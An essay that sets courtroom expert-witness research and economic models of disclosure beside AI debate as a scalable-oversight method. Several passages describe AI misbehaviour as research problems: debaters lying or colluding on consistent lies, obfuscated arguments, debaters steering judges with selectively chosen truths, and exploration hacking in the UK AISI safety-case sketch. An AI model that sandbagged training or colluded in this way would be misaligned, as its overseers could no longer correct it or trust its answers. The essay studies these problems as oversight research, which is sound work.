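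Other answers support the fear that choosing the expert decides the case. Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the disputed issue had been resolved in line with the appointed expert's advice. Of 58 judges, 51 said yes and two said no. The rest said that the expert had merely explained things or had been one source among several. In one case, a court-appointed doctor examined a large number of workers claiming damages over their working conditions. The jury followed the doctor's finding for every worker, whether it favored the worker or the company. Most of the judges whose experts testified said the experts were cross-examined, but none mentioned an expert being even slightly ruffled by it.

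This agreement could mean that the experts were right and that judges and juries sensibly believed them, or that people would have followed anyone the court endorsed. The survey cannot show which explanation is correct, because nobody knew the right answers. In 21 of the 51 cases, the judges volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or not the most important one. But one judge who opposed appointing experts said, "To appoint an expert is to decide the case." If courts do follow whoever they appoint, the choice of expert matters a great deal, and judges mostly found their experts through personal and professional contacts.

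### Who checks a neutral expert?

Switzerland gives some idea of what can happen when courts appoint almost all the experts. For *An American Advantage?*, Vuille and Thompson (2016) interviewed 13 Swiss and 11 American defence lawyers, all prominent in their fields, about DNA evidence in criminal cases. A Swiss magistrate directs the investigation and keeps a file that everyone can read. Seven accredited state laboratories do all the DNA testing, and none belongs to the police. Defence lawyers may put questions to the expert, ask the magistrate for a second expert, or hire their own if the client can pay in advance.

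The Swiss lawyers almost never did any of this for DNA. "When there is DNA or fingerprints, there's nothing we can do," one said. Another said she always examined the DNA evidence thoroughly, by which she meant checking that the samples' reference numbers matched. The laboratories' reports were usually two or three pages long, and none of the lawyers had heard of anyone requesting more. The Americans routinely asked for laboratory notes, raw data, contamination logs and the analyst's results on proficiency tests. They talked at length about mixed samples, accidental transfer of DNA and misleading statistics.

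The Americans might have been raising bogus objections for their clients, so Vuille and Thompson checked the complaints against the scientific literature and found ample support for virtually every one. In an experiment by Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian, seventeen qualified analysts re-examined a DNA mixture that had helped convict a man in Georgia of taking part in a gang rape. Only one agreed with the original analyst that the man could have contributed to it, while twelve excluded him and four found the evidence inconclusive. Swiss laboratories use the same general methods and face the same difficulties. After the interviews, at least two Swiss cases came to light in which DNA evidence had led to a wrongful conviction, apparently because somebody had switched samples.

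In earlier interviews with Swiss judges, lawyers and DNA experts, Vuille had found a likely reason for the lack of checking. The judges assumed defence lawyers would complain if something was wrong. The defence lawyers said, correctly, that the law made checking the judge's duty. Prosecutors relied on the evidence and had no wish to question it. As a result, nobody reviewed it carefully. Swiss lawyers who did push harder also risked disapproval. One went alone to a murder scene to measure distances, and the other parties reprimanded him for doubting the police.

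The study is small, found some of its participants through others, and relies on lawyers' accounts of their own work. The American lawyers were all DNA specialists, so the interviews don't show how an ordinary American defence lawyer handles DNA. Vuille and Thompson looked for Swiss specialists too but found none, which is itself a result. The interviews also don't show that American verdicts are more accurate. Lawyers can challenge DNA evidence for guilty clients just as they can for innocent ones, and one of the Americans contested the DNA on a gun even though a video showed his client committing the crime.

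The Swiss lawyers were less passive with psychiatrists. When a psychiatric report was unfavourable, they spent hours looking for weaknesses, searched for conflicting research and sometimes hired another psychiatrist. The procedure was broadly the same for both kinds of expert, so court appointment alone can't explain why they didn't scrutinise DNA evidence in the same way. They seem to have thought of psychiatry as interpretation and DNA analysis as measurement. Neutral experts may therefore be checked least in the fields that outsiders find hardest to follow, which are also the fields where courts most need them.

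*The Use and Misuse of Inquisitorial Experts* (Vuille and Thompson, 2014), an earlier conference summary of the project, reported that all the Swiss interviewees complained about a lack of transparency. Even personal experience of scientific errors had not made them more active. It suggests that adversarial experts might have an "epistemic advantage", meaning they may help courts learn more.

Swiss courts may be becoming less deferential to experts. An expert quoted in the Swiss research magazine *Horizons* says that courts in Switzerland and Germany had always taken an academic's testimony as true, and that hard questioning has only recently become more frequent. Her example suggests that such questioning can mislead a court. Defence lawyers noticed that a report cited an early study with too small a sample. The court rejected the report, even though the experts had mentioned the study only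 because it was the first on the subject, and every later study had reached the same conclusion.

### Finding someone who wants the truth

Neutral procedure depends on the court finding a competent person with no side to defend. Fourteen of the judges in the 1988 survey doubted that this was easy, and one said that most fields have no neutral experts. A toxicologist, for example, may have spent a career working in industry or campaigning against it. Even toxicologists with neither background may disagree about how much weight to give studies of rats, and a judge who picks one of them has settled that disagreement without hearing the arguments. Hand's idea of a board would help, since several experts could at least show where the field is divided.

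It also assumes that this person will work hard to find the truth when nobody gains from the effort. A party expert who misses a flaw in the opponent's study may lose the client the case, while a court's expert who misses it may never find out. Langbein's German experts have some reason to be careful, because they want further appointments and know that both parties will read the report. But an expert who depends on a judge for future work may also learn what that judge likes to hear, and readers who think the subject is beyond them do little to keep the expert careful.

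An AI developer who relied on a single neutral model instead of a debate would have the same problem. Besides being neutral, the model would have to look for its own mistakes on questions where no person could catch them.

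## The case for AI debate, and why its authors think it can avoid the faults of courts

AI debate assumes that developers cannot count on having a neutral expert. Either debater may lie if lying wins, so the scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

### Why lying might be harder

A liar has to keep the lie consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency. In an example from Irving and colleagues' photograph game, Alice says truthfully that the hidden picture shows a cat. She draws a small rectangle and says the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob claims the picture shows a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob has to explain that too. They continue until they disagree about a single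 pixel, which Alice reveals. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they only played it informally.

They also ran a software test in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were picked at random, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar took turns picking the pixels. The honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, and 74.4 per cent when the liar could change its answer. Neither player made arguments, so the test is weak evidence about debates in words, but it suggests that making the liar commit early helps the honest side.

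Irving and colleagues hope that, if the premise holds, training will settle at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. They think both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

### How a weak judge could settle a hard question

The mathematical case for debate is an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts questions by how much time or memory a computer needs to answer them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. They asked which yes-or-no questions this judge could settle with different kinds of help.

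| What the judge receives | When the answer is yes | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question q alone | H(q) accepts | P |
| One debater's evidence x | There is an x for which H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| Alice's claim x and Bob's reply y | There is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question | Alice has a winning answer to everything Bob can say | PSPACE |

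P contains the questions that the judge can answer unaided. NP contains those for which someone else can supply evidence that the judge can check quickly. Finding the factors of a large number may take a very long time, but anyone who receives them can check them by multiplying them together. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is which player would win a long board game if both played perfectly. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, much more.

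Irving and colleagues proved that for any question in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will pick the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. So in principle, a judge can settle much harder questions by listening to two opponents than by checking one expert's evidence. They compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

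Their worked example counts prime numbers, but a plain sum works the same way. Suppose a monitor in Ruth Keller's workshop recorded the solvent level on 1,024 days, and the readings total 5,000 units. The company's debater claims they total 4,200. The judge has no time to add 1,024 numbers but can add two. The rules require the company's debater to give a total for each half of the record, and it gives 2,000 for the first 512 days and 2,200 for the rest. At least one of these must be false, because the true totals would add up to 5,000. Keller's debater can calculate that the second half totals 3,000, so it challenges the 2,200. The company's debater must then split those 512 days into two groups of 256 and misstate the total for at least one of them, and so on.

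After ten halvings only one day is left. The company's debater has said that the monitor read 3 that day, but the judge checks the record and it shows 5. The judge has done ten small additions and looked up one number. About a million readings would take only twenty halvings. If the company's debater had told the truth, all its subtotals would have been correct, and the last reading would have matched whichever half Keller's debater chose at each step.

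The method depends on the opponent knowing the true subtotals and on the judge knowing how they combine. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies only and do not expect real AI systems to answer every question in PSPACE. They say the procedure works perfectly when a simple operation such as addition combines the considerations, but may not work in general. The evidence about Keller's kidneys doesn't combine this way, because there is no agreed rule for how much weight to give a study of rats, a reading from a monitor and a history of high blood pressure. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. They wanted experiments on this first, since people often find arguments about probability hard to judge.

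### Which complaints about courts this answers

AI debate can answer Learned Hand's complaint about jurors who must choose between experts in a way that trials can't, by narrowing the disagreement until the judge can settle it. Irving and colleagues imagine a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. The other, Bob, says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about a single logical inference. The judge might be able to check that inference without knowing what all the words mean. The researchers expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and they list their own doubts, including whether people are good at checking statements that contain words they don't understand.

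Michael and colleagues replied to the courtroom critics directly. Besides Jerome Frank's complaint that hostile advocates distort the facts, they listed several from Frankel and the legal scholar Keith Findley:

- The more skilful advocate, or the one with more tricks, can win a weak case.
- American prosecutors have more money than defence lawyers, and the police and forensic laboratories cooperate with them.
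- Advocates hide evidence before the trial in order to ambush the other side.
- Trials are so long and expensive that many defendants plead guilty instead, sometimes against their own interests.

They answered that using the same model for both sides, as self-play does, removes differences in skill and information. Long debates are also much easier to run with AI than with people in a courtroom. Replacing the contest with a neutral AI magistrate would require developers to reward the magistrate directly for seeking the truth. Nobody knows how to do that on questions people can't check, which is the problem debate is meant to solve.

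The first answer is partly right, since Keller's debater would never face a better-funded opponent. But equally skilled debaters are also equally skilled at misleading people, and one can still have an easier job than the other, because a false answer may be simpler than the true one or closer to what the judge already thinks. Irving and colleagues worry about a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, since people tend to rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion. They suggest using several judges, choosing judges who are less prone to this bias, or training them.

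The point about cost applies more to producing arguments than to judging them. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can keep only three in mind at a time. Such a judge can still count the score in a game of Go, but may be easier to mislead in an ordinary argument. The model that imitates the judge during training could read debates this long, but it will make its own errors.

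Michael and colleagues do not answer the complaint about ambushes separately, but AI debate probably deals with it better than any court could, because both debaters can read the same material. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal computations. They say this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute.

The argument about the magistrate is the most important of these replies, because it explains why an AI developer can't simply copy a German court. Langbein's remedy removes the party's fee and relies on a toxicologist with no client to mostly report what toxicologists believe. That is reasonable to expect of a professional with a reputation to protect, but less so of a model that was rewarded in training for answers people liked, because there is no fee to remove. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding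 both debaters whenever both were honest, but rejected the idea because, without an independent test of honesty, the two could collude on consistent lies.

This shows only that a neutral model would be hard to get, not that debate works. A developer might also train a model to be accurate on questions with known answers and hope that the accuracy carries over to harder ones. Debate also still requires a neutral judge.

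Michael and colleagues do not rebut the complaint about hostile versions of the facts. They say it is an open question whether weighing such versions leads to the truth, and they note Frank's further argument that judges reason towards conclusions they already favour. They describe their own experiment, in which people judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy, as encouraging but preliminary.

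### Errors that neither debater can find

In the dispute over the monitor, Keller's debater always knew which half was wrong. A debater who knows less may be sure that an argument contains a mistake but have no idea where it is. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this happened repeatedly when they staged debates between people about tricky physics questions. They called this an *obfuscated argument*.

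Suppose the company's debater calculates Keller's exposure in 100 steps, one of which contains an error that makes the result far too low. Keller's debater can tell that the result must be wrong, because her old blood tests show much more solvent than the calculation allows. But neither debater can tell which step is at fault. If Keller's debater has to pick one, it can only guess, and 99 times in 100 the judge will find nothing wrong with that step. An honest calculation would look almost the same, since every step the judge checked would be correct. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 90 steps, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. Keller's debater can present the blood tests as a separate argument, but then the company's debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere in that argument too.

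Barnes and Christiano give a cleaner example from cryptography. A quick test proves that a certain 617-digit number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. A liar who says the number is prime picks some value X, then claims first that the number has no prime factor below X and second that it has none above X. One of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably say which could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is an unusually hard problem. The physics questions worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every question they had been studying, and they found no feature that reliably distinguished these arguments from honest ones.

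They also describe a method in which the liar defends a false answer with a smaller claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true, then defends that claim the same way, and so on. The liar doesn't need to know where in the argument the falsehood ends up.

The problem is worst when an expert's knowledge comes from experience. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of something even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. After seeing hundreds of patients, Dr Adams might recognise solvent damage at once but be unable to find the faulty line in a long calculation that concludes there is none.

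The PSPACE result avoids this difficulty only because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can find any error. For debaters with realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can essentially be trusted only on problems in MA, a class like NP except that the judge may use random numbers when checking the proof. In practice, debaters would have to be able to write out the whole argument, so debate would lose most of the advantage that the PSPACE result seemed to offer.

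Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates, but both debaters knew the whole story and could quote the relevant passages. Barnes and Christiano had picked counterintuitive problems to find the limits of the method, so the two findings are compatible.

### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid the problem is to stop breaking claims into parts that nobody has checked. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) has one debater write out its entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The opponent reads all of it and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An error can't stay hidden, because the opponent can check every step itself.

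The method is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem would take, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One debater goes through the studies and predicts how people would judge each one, for example that 75 per cent of human raters would find a clear flaw in a particular study's methods. If the opponent disputes this prediction, raters look at only that study. The first debater wins the debate if close to 75 per cent of them find the flaw, and otherwise the opponent wins.

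The guarantee depends on the demanding assumptions that the debaters predict human judgements very accurately and that small errors in those judgements do not change the result much. The proofs also treat human judgement as the standard of correctness. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors leave open what happens when people answer some of the questions wrongly, and such mistakes are the main worry about juries.

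The written argument may also be too long. A 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, notes that an AI system may solve a problem with shortcuts that people cannot check. If its solution takes 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a layperson, the full argument has a million steps. The debaters could avoid writing most of them if the first debater wrote out only its own 1,000 steps, the opponent picked one, and the first explained that one, for a total of 2,000. But if the opponent doesn't know which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong, it has to ask for an explanation of every one, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

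### Making the other side find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes what each debater does. One debater, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. The prover gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to how far off the estimate was. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimates.

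In the 100-step calculation, Keller's debater no longer has to find the bad step. It can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 99 per cent chance of being correct. If the company's debater picks a step and says that 99 per cent is too low, it will gain 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 points in the other, for an average gain of zero. A prover that can't locate its own error therefore can't gain from it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, on average over many questions, the estimator can keep a dishonest prover's gain close to zero while using an amount of computation comparable to the prover's.

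An honest prover has a different problem, because a stubborn estimator can cast a little doubt on everything. The proof therefore requires the prover to have a *stable* argument. If the chance of error in each smaller claim is at most ε, the chance that the errors overturn the conclusion must be at most ρ times ε, where ρ is a fairly small number. The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 per cent chance of being overturned.

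An argument in which every step must hold becomes less stable as it gets longer. Keller's case might have four steps: she breathed in the solvent, enough of it reached her kidneys, that amount harms people, and it harmed her. A 1 per cent doubt about each could add up to 4 per cent, which is still tolerable. Over 100 steps, the same doubt about each could add up to 100 per cent.

The prover must also be able to answer correctly when asked about its own smaller claims. If it can't, or if it has no stable argument, it may lose even though its conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge can't tell such an argument from a false one. They say that debate needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. They expect stability where people combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, such as in empirical science and legal arguments. The literature on a solvent fits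 that description better than a long reconstruction of one worker's exposure does.

In practice, the estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of claims the prover makes at once, because it has to consider every combination of true and false claims. The 100 steps would therefore have to come a few at a time. The guaranteed reward for honesty also shrinks with every level of the argument. According to the theorem, with ρ at 4 and an argument ten levels deep, an honest prover can count on only about one four-millionth of a point, while the last round alone is worth up to a whole point. Training might not pick up such a small advantage.

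The first version of the main theorem, published in June 2025, was wrong because its definition of stability didn't work. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as co-authors, found the error and repaired the proof. The corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Accurate statements with a second purpose

These methods try to secure a correct verdict, but a debater can often win with several different sets of accurate statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies what a debater might do with that choice. In its example, one debater honestly shows that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that also suggests poor maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict but also picks up a hint about the cause, which nobody had asked about.

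They analysed this mathematically in the doubly-efficient method, where a debater reports a probability at each step and the opponent can object successfully only to a fairly large error. A debater can move every report slightly up or down, depending on the fact it wants to reveal. Each change is too small for a successful objection and barely affects the debater's chance of winning. Until nothing is left to reveal, the total information revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps multiplied by the square of the size of each change.

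Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent object to a steady drift across many reports as well as to a single bad report. With a window of 100 steps, the opponent could catch a drift one tenth as large as the smallest error it could challenge in a single step, though the judge would have more to check.

This result is weaker than a proof that true evidence can mislead a judge, because in the model the hint is accurate and the verdict stays correct. Holland and colleagues measured what could be inferred from the record of the debate, but didn't test whether a person would notice the hint or believe it. In a footnote they mention a debater that tries to push the judge towards a belief it has chosen, but they don't analyse that case. They cite work by Hu and colleagues on language models that manipulate beliefs without saying anything directly false. Trial lawyers know this kind of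 selection well. While proving that the solvent damaged her kidneys, Keller's lawyers might choose documents that also make the company look callous, in the hope of larger damages.

### What debate would need around it

Even perfect rules wouldn't make an AI system safe if training failed to teach the system to play well, or if the system behaved differently afterwards. In 2025 the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched a *safety case* based on debate for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

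The sketch combines debate with five other things, including a set of rules that defeats obfuscated arguments. The team had prover–estimator debate in mind for these rules, but noted that they would not catch a debater who used the same word in different senses in different parts of an argument. A judge who sees only the last small claim could easily miss the switch, whereas jurors who hear the whole testimony at least have a chance to notice it.

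Developers would also need evidence that the debaters are trying to win. A model could avoid certain good counterarguments during training so that training never reinforced them, which UK AISI calls *exploration hacking*. If both debaters did this, they would look like honest opponents with nothing left to say. UK AISI says nobody yet has a robust way to rule it out.

Training would have to continue after deployment, with debates about the system's answers and actions, because new kinds of work might otherwise change its behaviour. The team also restricts the sketch to low-stakes settings, in which a few bad actions can't do much damage. In its example, the AI system works for 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Another copy of the model debates the paper several times, and the developers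 use the paper only if it passes every time. UK AISI argues that even if every remaining error did as much harm as possible, the system couldn't make enough errors in one run to cause a disaster.

The remaining requirement is good human judgement, which the team expected to be among the hardest to meet. Judges' random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but consistent mistakes will not. The team suggested better tools for judges, and perhaps a rule that lets debaters block claims that people tend to misjudge. It did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

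## When the wish to win forces the facts out

Defenders of adversarial procedure and designers of AI debate both expect a party to correct a falsehood that would hurt its case. Economists have worked out when this is true. Their models leave out most of what happens in a courtroom, but the assumptions are exact, so a reader can change one at a time and see which results no longer hold.

### A sceptical decider or an opponent

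*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all relevant information. It assumes that a party can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

Under that assumption, one party may be enough. Suppose the jurors know that the company once measured the solvent in Ruth Keller's workshop on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous). The company will show a 1, so silence implies at least a 2. A company with a 2 will then show it too, so that the jurors don't suspect a 3, 4 or 5. The same goes for 3 and 4, so jurors who follow the reasoning to the end will treat silence as a 5. Economists call this *unravelling*. It works only if the jurors know what the company tested for, know what the company wants, and draw the right conclusion from its silence. Jurors who think silence means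 nothing might assume a middling 3, and the company would then hide a 4 or a 5.

Now suppose Keller's lawyers have a copy of the measurement, which was 4, and the jurors are naive.

1. The jurors are about to decide on a mistaken belief, for example that the level was 3.
2. Because the two sides want opposite things, the mistake hurts one of them. Here it hurts Keller.
3. She has the measurement and shows it.
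4. The jurors recognise it as proof and change their minds.

If the jurors had believed 5, the company would have shown the same document. One side or the other wants to correct any belief except the true one. The jurors don't have to know what evidence might exist or think about anyone's motives, because the side hurt by a mistake will show the evidence that corrects it. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that strongly opposed interests can substitute for sophistication in the decider. Having several parties is not enough, because a second manufacturer of the same solvent would also want to hide the 4.

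*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) includes a recent version of the result for a choice between two options. Each side may give precise evidence, vague evidence or none, but nothing that rules out the truth. With two opposed sides, the decider chooses correctly in every equilibrium. This is stronger than showing that some equilibrium leads to the correct choice, since such games often have others that lead to wrong ones. A lone advocate, however, can win some cases it ought to lose.

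Real evidence often consists of many studies, none of which settles the matter alone. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a 1996 model by Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi in which each side searches for evidence at a cost and the jury naively treats the evidence it sees as a random sample. When both sides produce evidence in the model, the jury still reaches the decision that full information would justify, because the two sides' selective presentations offset each other.

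The offsetting depends on how the evidence is spread out. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000), a later comparison, models an adversarial court that relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side and a neutral investigator who averages a sample. Suppose five studies find that the solvent raises the risk of kidney disease by 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent. Keller shows the 20, the company shows the 0, and a jury that splits the difference arrives at 10, which is also the average. If the highest result were an outlying 60 instead, the average would rise to 18 but the midpoint would rise to 30. The parties have better information, but the investigator is neutral, and Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither procedure is always better.

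### When a party may have nothing to show

Milgrom and Roberts's correction mechanism works only if the injured side has the proof. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1996; journal version 1998) considers parties who may not have it. Silence is then ambiguous, because a quiet party might be hiding evidence or might have found none.

A simple example shows how Shin's argument works. Before the trial, it is equally likely that the solvent did or did not cause Keller's illness. If it did, her lawyers can prove it with probability 0.9. If it didn't, the company can prove that with probability 0.5. Neither can prove anything false. Out of 100 such trials, the court should expect these results:

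| What the court sees | Solvent caused the illness | Solvent did not |
|---|---|---|
| Keller's side proves its case | 45 | 0 |
| The company proves its case | 0 | 25 |
| Neither proves anything | 5 | 25 |

The first two rows give 70 correct decisions. In the other 30 trials, the company is right five times as often as Keller, because her side would probably have had proof if there had been any. A decider who understands this finds for the company whenever both sides are silent and is right in 95 of 100 trials, compared with 85 for one who tosses a coin in those cases.

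An investigator who finds proof with probability 0.7, whichever side is right, is as well informed as the parties are on average, since their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. But a failed search is equally likely in either case, so it is no evidence of which side is right. The investigator has to guess in 30 of 100 trials and is right in 85 overall. Shin reached a similar conclusion in a fuller model, finding that adversarial procedure is strictly better even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties.

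The result also depends on the decider interpreting silence correctly. A decider who wrongly thought the company was the better-informed side would find for Keller when both sides were silent, and would be right in only 75 trials, worse than tossing a coin. If both sides had a 0.7 chance of finding proof, the decider could learn nothing from silence, so the parties would do no better than the investigator.

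More surprisingly, the company, as the weaker side, doesn't make the decider any more accurate here. If it never had any proof, the decider could still find for it whenever Keller's side failed to prove its case, and would still be right 95 times in 100. Raising the company's chance of having proof from 0.5 to 0.6 wouldn't change that, while raising Keller's from 0.9 to 1 would remove the remaining errors. This fits a result in the 1997 version of Shin's paper, that improvements in a party's information bring increasing returns and improvements in the arbitrator's do not. In this case, one well-informed party and a well-placed burden of proof are enough to produce all of the decider's accuracy. The opponent matters more when the decider doesn't know which side should have had the proof.

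A party may also show some of its evidence and hide the rest. *Adversarial disclosure with cross examination* extends Shin's model to this case. Keller's lawyers might present a suggestive biopsy and leave out a decisive blood test. The company's lawyer then picks questions that make Keller's side look as if it is hiding something. Some honest witnesses will fail cross-examination along with the dishonest ones.

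If Keller's own lawyer can't question the witness again afterwards, cross-examination turns some wrong verdicts for Keller into wrong verdicts for the company, without making a wrong verdict less likely for any given body of evidence. It also makes evidence less valuable to her, so her lawyers search less hard for it and the verdicts get worse overall. A second round of questions by her own lawyer reduces errors, although the incentive to search is still weaker than it would be without cross-examination. Debaters who take turns have the same chance to reply, except to the final turn.

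### Who pays for the search

The discussion so far has assumed that people need no incentive to look for evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines how to motivate that search. In its model, nobody can observe how hard an investigator works, and pay can depend only on the final decision.

Suppose a court can give Keller everything she asks for, give her nothing, or order a compromise. It orders the compromise if it sees no evidence, or if strong evidence on each side cancels out. The court hires one investigator to look for evidence on both sides. If the investigator earns a bonus whenever the court departs from the compromise, the investigator will stop after finding good evidence for one side, since evidence for the other would lead the court to compromise. If the bonus is for the compromise, the investigator can earn it by doing nothing. The court can get both sides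 investigated by hiring an advocate for each and paying whichever one the decision favors, but both advocates will then hide evidence that hurts their side.

This is a more precise version of the earlier worry that a court-appointed expert has little to gain from extra effort. It also describes AI debate better than it describes a trial, because the verdict determines an AI debater's reward but usually doesn't determine an expert witness's fee.

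The North Carolina experiments only partly supported the idea that the wish to win brings out the facts, because students working for a favourable verdict searched harder only when they were losing. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates keep searching only if they expect more evidence to be worth the effort, and a student who is already winning may not expect that.

### When speaking is expensive

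Presenting evidence in court costs money because experts charge fees and lawyers have to sort through documents. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) starts with a dispute over the size of an award, in which both parties know the correct figure and can prove it at a fixed cost. If the judge would otherwise award $500,000 and proof costs $50,000, Keller, the plaintiff, will testify only if the correct award is at least $550,000, and the company only if it is at most $450,000. Between those figures, neither testifies and the judge awards $500,000. They never both testify, because one proof settles the matter and a second would waste money.

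Emons and Fluet compared this with a judge who decides in advance whether to hear nobody, one party or both. All the testimony in their inquisitorial procedure still comes from the interested parties, so the comparison does not test neutral experts. The judge does better by taking control when accuracy matters very little, because the court can then save the cost of testimony. The same is true when accuracy matters a great deal, because requiring one party to testify removes all error. Between these extremes, it is better to let the parties choose, because they stay quiet when the award would be roughly right anyway and testify when it would be badly wrong.

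Adding an opponent can also make a party say less. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) studied parties who hold different pieces of evidence, or possibly none, before a decider who reasons correctly about silence. Suppose Keller's lawyers have an even chance of finding a study, and the probability that the solvent is to blame, judged from that study alone, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If showing the study is free, the jurors' estimate after silence is about 41 per cent. Her lawyers will show any study that supports a higher probability than that and hide the rest. Kartik and colleagues proved that, when disclosure is free, adding an opponent does not change this threshold.

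If showing a study is as bad for her lawyers as losing ten percentage points of the jury's belief, the threshold for showing one rises to about 52 per cent, and jurors who hear nothing settle at about 42. When the company has an expert too, lawyers holding a 52 per cent study expect the other side's evidence to move the jury, on average, from 42 towards 52, because they believe their own study. Keeping quiet now does them less harm, so they no longer show the study. Kartik and colleagues found that adding a second party, even one with opposite interests, can leave the decider worse off. They present this as a qualification to arguments such as Shin's.

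The effect reverses when a side loses money or reputation by hiding evidence. Each side then discloses more because the other does, and adding another party always helps the decider. This may be why the partisan students in North Carolina hid slightly less when they faced another partisan, who could expose what they left out.

Emons and Fluet (2019) likewise found that some information never comes out when reporting is costly, and that a decider can sometimes gain by committing in advance not to listen to one of the parties.

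### When a party can bend the evidence

Few expert opinions are as hard to forge as a measurement in a sealed file. Emons and Fluet therefore also let the parties exaggerate, at a cost that grows with the exaggeration. Experts might charge more, for example, the further they have to stretch the truth. In the earlier version of the paper, Emons and Fluet (2009) set the cost of claiming a figure *x*ᵢ when the truth is *x* at

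γ + ½(*x*ᵢ − *x*)²

where γ is the fixed cost of testifying. With this formula, exaggerating by 0.1 units costs only 0.005, but would bring in another 0.1 if the judge believed it. So everyone who testifies exaggerates, except at the exact point where testifying starts to pay. A plaintiff whose true claim is one unit past that point overstates it by about 0.84. Further out, the overstatement grows towards one unit but never reaches it.

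The judge in this model knows all of this, subtracts the exaggeration and awards the right amount, so lying wastes money without misleading anyone. A jury that believed the expert would award too much, and a jury that suspected exaggeration but misjudged its size would award too much or too little.

If the judge orders both sides to testify, each exaggerates less than it would alone, because the judge gives each claim less weight. The judge can also average the two claims. When lying costs a lot and testifying costs little, Emons and Fluet prefer this to letting the parties decide whether to testify. They call this procedure inquisitorial, but AI debate also requires both sides to speak.

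Correcting for exaggeration is harder when the question is yes or no. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) models two fully informed parties with opposite interests, who face larger penalties for bigger lies, and a decider who chooses between two options. A jury that must name a figure can match each claim to a different truth, but when there are only two options, every winning claim gets a party the same result. In the equilibria that Vaccari considers reasonable, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. The decider learns the truth only some of the time and makes mistakes.

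There are also equilibria in which the decider is always right, but they require the decider to hold the strange belief that a party making an unexpected claim has deliberately hurt its own case. In Vaccari's main equilibrium, when the two sides are evenly matched, the decider follows whichever one makes the more extreme claim. This makes some sense, because an extreme claim is easiest to make when it is nearly true. But if lying gets harder at an increasing rate as the lie grows, the parties tell big lies more often than small ones.

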